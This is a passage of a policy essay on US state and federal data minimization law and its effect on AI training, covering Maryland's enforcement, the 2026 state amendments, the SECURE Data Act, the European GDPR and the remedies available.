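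Ustaran thinks AI and minimization are compatible as long as the data is necessary "for the training that is being undertaken". This holds under a procedural rule, because a company can name training as its purpose. Under a substantive rule, the company would have to show that the training itself was necessary for what the consumer requested, and Ustaran's argument does not help it show this. He and CIPL make a reasonable case that AI developers can operate under the kind of minimization found in most existing laws, which is the kind EPIC considers too weak.

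### Rules on data or rules on harms

Reed Freeman, a partner at the law firm ArentFox Schiff, objects to the stricter kind of data minimization rule, which lets companies use data only for the purpose for which the consumer provided it. If a state adopts such a rule, he told Bloomberg, "You can't train." He would prefer rules on specific harms, such as the misuse of AI in hiring or lending.

Freeman overstates the effect, since developers could still train on de-identified data and much of the open web. *The American Privacy Rights Act's Hidden AI Ban*, an article by Lekas and van Seventer in Techdirt, makes the point more carefully. It argues that the 2024 federal bill would have prohibited companies from training "multipurpose AI models" on personal data. The bill contained no such ban, but a model meant for many uses has no specific purpose by which to judge what data it needs.

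This reading of the bill is probably correct, at least for data that customers provide for another purpose. However, EPIC and its allies would not see this effect as an accident, since Kak had asked Congress for such limits. The two sides largely agree about how a strict law would affect training on customer data, but disagree about whether that effect would be bad.

Rules on harms have the advantage that they can apply to a discriminatory lender whatever data it used. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, likewise wants policymakers to regulate harmful outputs rather than training inputs. ICLE's *LLMs Are Not Databases* supports this approach with the finding that language models rarely reproduce their training text word for word.

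The best reply is that some harms do not depend on what a model produces. Hackers can steal five years of stored chats, and the police can demand them, even if the model never repeats a line. By the time a rule on outputs applies, the company already has the data. Regulators can sometimes make the company delete it. King and colleagues cite three cases in which the FTC made companies delete personal data and the algorithms trained on it, but as of 2025 the agency had not acted against a large language model developer over privacy. Kak also doubted that flexible rules would satisfy companies that can play one regulatory regime off against another.

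Jennifer Huddleston, a senior fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, testified to House members in 2024 that requirements to minimize or delete data "could disrupt AI". She argued that larger and more diverse datasets can reduce bias and improve medical models, and that nobody yet knows all the uses that data might have.

Her point about bias supports an exception for detecting and correcting it, but not a general permission to collect data, because an enormous dataset can still contain very few people from a particular group. The point about unknown uses is harder to answer, because a limit on reuse does prevent some research, and no one can count the discoveries that companies would otherwise have made.

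EPIC answers that regulation can also stimulate invention, and told a House working group that it was "badly needed to encourage privacy-protective innovations". King and colleagues give examples of what this might mean: Apple does not train its AI systems on user data, and the Swiss company Proton keeps no logs of chats. But both companies made these choices without the law that EPIC wants, and neither example has much bearing on the medical research that concerns Huddleston.

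### Inferences from permitted data

A company that collects only the data it needs may still infer things its customers never told it. Nicholas Stewart of the Justice Education Project, a criminal justice reform group, raised this objection at an event covered in StateScoop's *AI-driven data inferencing is outpacing state privacy protections, watchdogs warn*. He said privacy law covers what people share and what companies sell, but "does not govern what they infer". Sara Geoghegan, who runs EPIC's consumer privacy program, gave an example at the same event. A single location reading at a dialysis center could mean that someone's car broke down there, but three visits a week, each lasting three hours, suggest kidney disease.

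Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit advocacy group, thinks some existing laws already cover such cases. Many states define sensitive data as data that "reveals" a trait such as a health diagnosis or a religious belief. Null argues that ordinary records reveal a trait if a company can infer it from them, so they deserve the stricter protection given to sensitive data. This reading is plausible, but it could make nearly all data sensitive, since a good enough model can infer something private from a grocery list. Whether the list counted as sensitive would also depend on the company's software.

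A limit on use deals with the problem more directly. Drawing an inference is a form of processing, so EPIC's model act would let a company do it only when necessary for the requested product. A grocer could use a shopping list to deliver the shopping but not to guess who was ill. Maryland limits only the collection of ordinary data, which leaves a larger gap. EPIC complained to the FTC about a similar gap in federal enforcement when Meta planned to use chatbot conversations for advertising. EPIC wrote that if the commission did nothing, companies would conclude that there were "no enforceable limits" on such conversations or on what AI infers from them.

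Schroeder's comment to TIME in November 2026 about how fast AI can sort data helps explain why this has become more urgent. The expense of sorting used to limit companies' use of data, because few would have paid analysts to study every customer's grocery list. A test that applies only at collection would not address this change. Limits on use and retention would still apply, but regulators would find them harder to enforce than limits on selling data, because a sale involves a buyer and a contract, while an inference may never leave the company's own computers.

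## 2026: enforcement, federal preemption and laws on specific uses of AI

Maryland's law is the best test so far of whether a substantive minimization rule restrains AI in practice, but the test has barely begun. The act took effect in October 2025, but the law firm Manatt, in its guide *Now in Effect*, agrees with CCIA that it applies only to processing from 1 April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Maryland Privacy Crackdown Raises Bar for Disclosure Compliance* (2025) gives the same date for the start of enforcement. On that reading, the state had about eight months to act before December 2026. The attorney general appears to have announced no enforcement action under the law in that time, over AI or anything else.

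### Maryland's first year

The attorney general's staff had expected to do little. In the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *OAG Privacy Legislation Enforcement Status Report* (2025), they told legislators that the act had come with no extra money or staff. The office had asked for four more people, the minimum it thought meaningful enforcement required. It had no technologists and only one attorney with the expertise to run privacy investigations, who could work on them only part-time. Connecticut, a smaller state, had six attorneys and a technical expert.

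This shortage matters for AI because chatbot users can't see whether their messages went into a training set, so they may not know they have anything to complain about. The office pointed out that privacy violations happen inside companies' networks and often produce no complaints, so a regulator has to look for them. But it expected to carry out "limited to no proactive sweeps or investigations". A bill to create a data protection division in the office passed the state Senate in 2026 but stalled in a House committee, according to LegiScan's *MD SB564* (2026). LegiScan's *MD SB569* (2026) tracks another bill, which would have changed the limits on collection but never left a Senate committee.

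The Maryland Office of the Attorney General's guidance, *Data Privacy in Maryland*, tells businesses to judge what is "reasonably necessary" by how a reasonable consumer would expect a company to use the data. The guidance does not mention training, but it helps the state's side of the argument about chatbots because it makes later use of the data relevant to whether collecting it was lawful. However, a test based on expectations becomes easier to pass as a practice spreads. A developer could argue that consumers now expect training, since all six companies that King and colleagues studied appear to train on chats by default.

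Legislators also amended the act in 2026. One change, which took effect on 1 July, prohibits companies, in certain circumstances, from knowingly selling personal data to government bodies that take part in civil immigration enforcement (Maryland General Assembly, *Data Privacy*, 2026).

A change to the definition of sensitive data matters more for AI. The definition now includes data that a company infers from personal data and uses to indicate a sensitive trait, according to *Maryland becomes first state to ban targeted food pricing*, a post by the privacy software company Sourcepoint. If a grocer guessed from a customer's shopping list that she was diabetic and acted on the guess, it would have to show that this was strictly necessary for something she requested. The amendment closes much of the gap that Maryland's rule on ordinary data left for inferences, but someone still has to discover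 that the grocer made the guess.

In August 2026 EPIC, the immigrant advocacy group We Are CASA and ten other organisations asked Maryland's attorney general to act against several data brokers. Joffe-Block (2026) reported in *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers* that the complaint accuses Penlink, Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis, Flock Safety and others of selling location data to law enforcement, selling data to immigration authorities, or both. Penlink and Thomson Reuters denied breaking the law, and the attorney general's office declined to comment. Although the complaint concerns sales of data rather than AI systems, it may be a sensible place for a small office to start, because a ban on selling location data is much easier to apply than a test of what is reasonably necessary.

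### Connecticut, Vermont and Massachusetts

Connecticut considered a Maryland-style rule in 2025 and decided against it. Colorado and Oregon did the same, according to Kim in *The Connecticut Data Privacy Act Gets an Overhaul (Again)*. Connecticut's amendments, most of which took effect on 1 July 2026, replaced "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" with "reasonably necessary and proportionate". Companies still measure necessity against the purposes they have disclosed, although the new wording sounds like Maryland's. Kim doubts that the new phrase changes much.

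Other parts of the amendments deal with AI more directly. A company must now disclose whether it collects, uses or sells personal data to train large language models. This applies notice and choice to AI, since companies must disclose the training but don't have to limit it. The amendments also list factors for deciding when a new use of old data requires consent, including what the consumer reasonably expected when the company collected it. These factors make it a little harder for a developer to rely on a vague purpose in its privacy policy.

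Connecticut legislators rejected a substantive rule for adults but adopted something close to one for minors. An online service may process a minor's data only where this is reasonably necessary to provide the service, and for most purposes the minor's consent no longer exempts the service from this limit.

Vermont followed Connecticut with a law that ties data collection to disclosed purposes. Governor Phil Scott signed it on 16 June 2026, two years after vetoing a stricter bill, and it takes effect in 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* counts it as the 23rd comprehensive state privacy law.

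Massachusetts may join Maryland in enacting a general substantive rule on data minimization. In June 2026 its House voted 146 to 0 for a bill that would require data collection to be proportionate to providing the services a person requested, according to House Speaker Ron Mariano's post *House Passes Landmark Data Privacy Legislation with Strong Consumer Protections*. Individuals could sue in some cases, according to WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026). The Senate had already passed its own version 40 to 0, and Advocate News reported that a committee would reconcile the two. Quinlan (2026) did not include the bill among the new state laws listed in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* in late September, and no state appears to have enacted such a rule since Maryland.

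### The SECURE Data Act

Congress could displace these laws, including Maryland's. In April 2026, House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act, a comprehensive privacy bill sponsored by Representative John Joyce of Pennsylvania. Duball reports in *US Republicans introduce latest comprehensive privacy legislation* that the Republicans had consulted interested parties for more than a year.

In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the SECURE Data Act*, Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology made the critics' case against the bill. According to Null, the bill takes its minimization standard from most state laws. A company must get consent to handle sensitive data it does not need for the service, but the bill defines sensitive data narrowly. Health data, for example, counts only if it concerns a diagnosis.

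The bill also exempts internal research to develop or improve products, services and technologies. Null called this "basically the AI training data exemption" and thinks it would mean the law didn't cover data collected for training at all. He may be overstating its effect, because a court could distinguish research from the routine training of a commercial model. But the exemption, like the one in Connecticut's law, would give developers a strong argument that training is exempt.

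The SECURE Data Act's preemption clause matters more to Schroeder's argument than its weak minimization rule. Normally a federal law overrides a state law only where a company cannot obey both, so a weak federal rule would leave Maryland's in place. But this bill would override any state law that "relates to" one of its provisions. Null expects it to displace the Illinois biometric law that restrained Clearview AI, because the bill covers biometric data. He also expects it to displace state civil rights laws, because it contains a line on discrimination.

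Individuals could not sue under the bill, and state attorneys general could enforce it only in federal court. Maryland's attorney general joined 17 other attorneys general and state agencies in opposing it (Maryland Office of the Attorney General, *Attorney General Brown Opposes Federal Legislation That Would Weaken State Privacy Protections*, 2026). The group included Virginia's attorney general, whose state's privacy law had received a failing grade on EPIC's scorecard.

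The bill's supporters argue that companies need one national standard. IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026) describes a House hearing on 3 June at which Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce said that small businesses were struggling with differences between state laws. Each new state law strengthens this complaint, but it doesn't justify a weak national standard. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House commerce committee, emphasized AI and foreign competition: "We're not competing with Europe to regulate. We're competing with China to innovate."

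Caitriona Fitzgerald, testifying for EPIC at the same hearing, argued that passing the bill would be worse than passing no federal privacy law (EPIC, 2026). That view is reasonable for residents of Maryland or Illinois, but less obviously right for people in the 27 states without a comprehensive privacy law, who would probably gain something from a federal consent requirement for sensitive data.

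The bill seems to have made no progress since the hearing. In September Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP told Quinlan that the chance of Congress passing a comprehensive privacy law in 2026 was "vanishingly small", because few legislative days remained and no bipartisan bill had momentum. The SECURE Data Act will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first. Zweifel-Keegan still expected the bill to influence later proposals.

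### The White House framework

AI legislation could also override state privacy laws. On 20 March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress displace state laws that would hinder a national strategy for "global AI dominance". Its framework also calls for making federal datasets available for AI training. Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

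EPIC complained that the framework omits general privacy protections. Those protections could go in a separate bill, and House Republicans introduced a privacy bill a month later. But if Null is right about the research exemption, that bill would not regulate most training data, so the two proposals together would not supply the missing protections.

The framework would spare general consumer protection laws and laws that protect children. EPIC objects that these exceptions do not mention state privacy laws. Maryland could argue that its act is a consumer protection law, but it might have to win that argument in court. For now, as EPIC acknowledges, the framework is only a set of recommendations and does not change any law.

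### Prices and wages

Besides advocating data minimization, Schroeder testified to a Colorado House committee in March 2026 in support of a bill on surveillance pricing and wages. These practices use someone's personal data to set the price they pay or the wage they earn. EPIC said the bill would protect people in Colorado from algorithms that exploit their data in this way.

Such a bill restricts a use of data that a limit on collection may not prevent. A shop can have good reasons to keep a customer's purchase history, such as handling returns. Maryland's collection rule would not clearly stop the shop from charging her more for diapers once the history suggests that she has a newborn. EPIC's model act might, because it also limits processing, but the shop could argue that setting a price is part of selling a product, an argument that a specific ban would rule out.

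The Colorado bill also covers wages, which many privacy laws would not reach. Maryland's act, for example, does not protect people acting in an employment context. It would therefore not restrict a plan Null described to Hendrix, in which Meta would record what its employees type and how they move their mouse to train AI to do their jobs.

According to the Maryland General Assembly (2026), Governor Moore signed a narrower pricing bill on 28 April that bars food retailers and delivery services from using consumers' personal data to set prices. Customer Experience Dive (2026) reported that his office called it the first ban of its kind in the country, which implies that Colorado had not enacted its bill by then. Maryland already had the strictest data minimization rule of any state, but its legislators evidently did not expect that rule to deal with pricing.

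Schroeder's testimony also narrows her disagreement with critics such as Reed Freeman, who wants rules on particular harms instead of strict minimization. Schroeder and EPIC want both. The drawback of relying only on specific bans is that legislators must notice each practice and pass a law against it. Maryland's law, for example, covers groceries but not airline tickets.

### Europe since 2018

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has required minimization since 2018, yet companies have built and sold large models in Europe. This is good evidence that a minimization rule need not amount to a ban on AI. It also complicates Schroeder's case, because such a rule may not restrain developers much.

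The effect of European privacy law on AI depends largely on how regulators apply it. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advised that developers may be able to train models on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest" in doing so. They must need the data for that purpose, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the interest. The board left national regulators to judge each case. It also warned that unlawful training could make the later use of a model unlawful.

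National regulators have mostly changed the terms on which companies release AI products. Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, until OpenAI gave people more information and a way to object to training. Meta postponed training on Europeans' public posts in 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, then went ahead in May 2025 with a form for objections. Europeans might not have received these concessions without the law, but neither company had to give up its product.

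Europe is an imperfect guide to how EPIC's proposal would work, because the European rule is procedural and a developer can name training as its purpose. But European law has no general exemption for publicly available information, so it applies to scraping that EPIC's model act would mostly permit. EPIC's proposal is stricter but narrower in scope, so it might restrain some developers more than European law does and others less.

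A June 2025 analysis that EPIC lists among Schroeder's posts credits the regulation with inspiring privacy laws around the world and changing how international companies do business, "sometimes to their chagrin". It also calls the law's future uncertain. The regulation has influenced other countries' laws, but that does not show that it has led companies to collect less data.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen the regulation. The proposal would confirm that developing and running AI systems can be a legitimate interest and narrow the definition of personal data. This suggests the existing law does place some burden on AI developers, though part of that burden may come from uncertainty about what the law allows.

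In April 2026, EPIC and other American groups urged EU leaders to defend digital rights. Schroeder said that the US government's failure to protect privacy should not lead to "the rest of the world lowering their own standards". If Europe lowered its standards, American advocates would lose their best example of a large economy with both a general privacy law and a market for AI.

### Remedies

Caroline Aiello argues in *Data Minimization's Wolf Problem* that minimization rules achieve little without strong remedies, comparing the rules to the US Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches. In *Wolf v. Colorado* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the ban applied to the states but let state courts keep using evidence the police had obtained illegally. The court assumed that lawsuits and disciplinary action would deter the police. Twelve years later, in *Mapp v. Ohio*, it abandoned that assumption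 and required state courts to exclude such evidence.

Aiello thinks most privacy laws create the same situation that existed between the two cases, when there was a right on paper but little to deter violations. She wants Congress to list prohibited uses of data and back the list with federal enforcement and serious penalties.

The closest equivalent in AI to excluding evidence would be an order to delete a model trained on unlawfully collected data, because deletion takes away what the company gained. The FTC has obtained such orders in a few cases. The Maryland Office of the Attorney General has joined a letter asking Congress to require the deletion of unlawfully collected information "and related AI models", although the letter was about surveillance by federal agencies.

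The comparison is weak because prosecutors have to produce their evidence in court, where the defendant can challenge how the police got it, while a developer does not normally have to show anyone its training data. A severe remedy may deter little if regulators seldom discover the violation.

Maryland's penalties, for example, are large enough, but the state lacks the staff to investigate. They reach $10,000 per violation and $25,000 for repeat violations. If each person's data counted as a separate violation, unlawful training on 300,000 users' chats could cost a company up to $3 billion, twice the minimum damages those users could seek under EPIC's model act.

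California, which has a dedicated privacy agency, shows that regulators can enforce a minimization rule. Aiello cites a settlement in which the clothing retailer Todd Snyder paid more than $300,000, partly because it had demanded photographs of customers' identification before letting them exercise some of their privacy rights. Unlawful AI training would be much harder to find than that violation, which was visible to anyone who tried to use those rights.

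Private lawsuits, which EPIC favours, would add lawyers and money to the search for violations. They would not fully solve the problem, because people rarely sue over something they don't know about. Vermont's legislators gave enforcement to the attorney general alone, but declared that they will consider letting individuals sue if the office does not receive enough money and staff.
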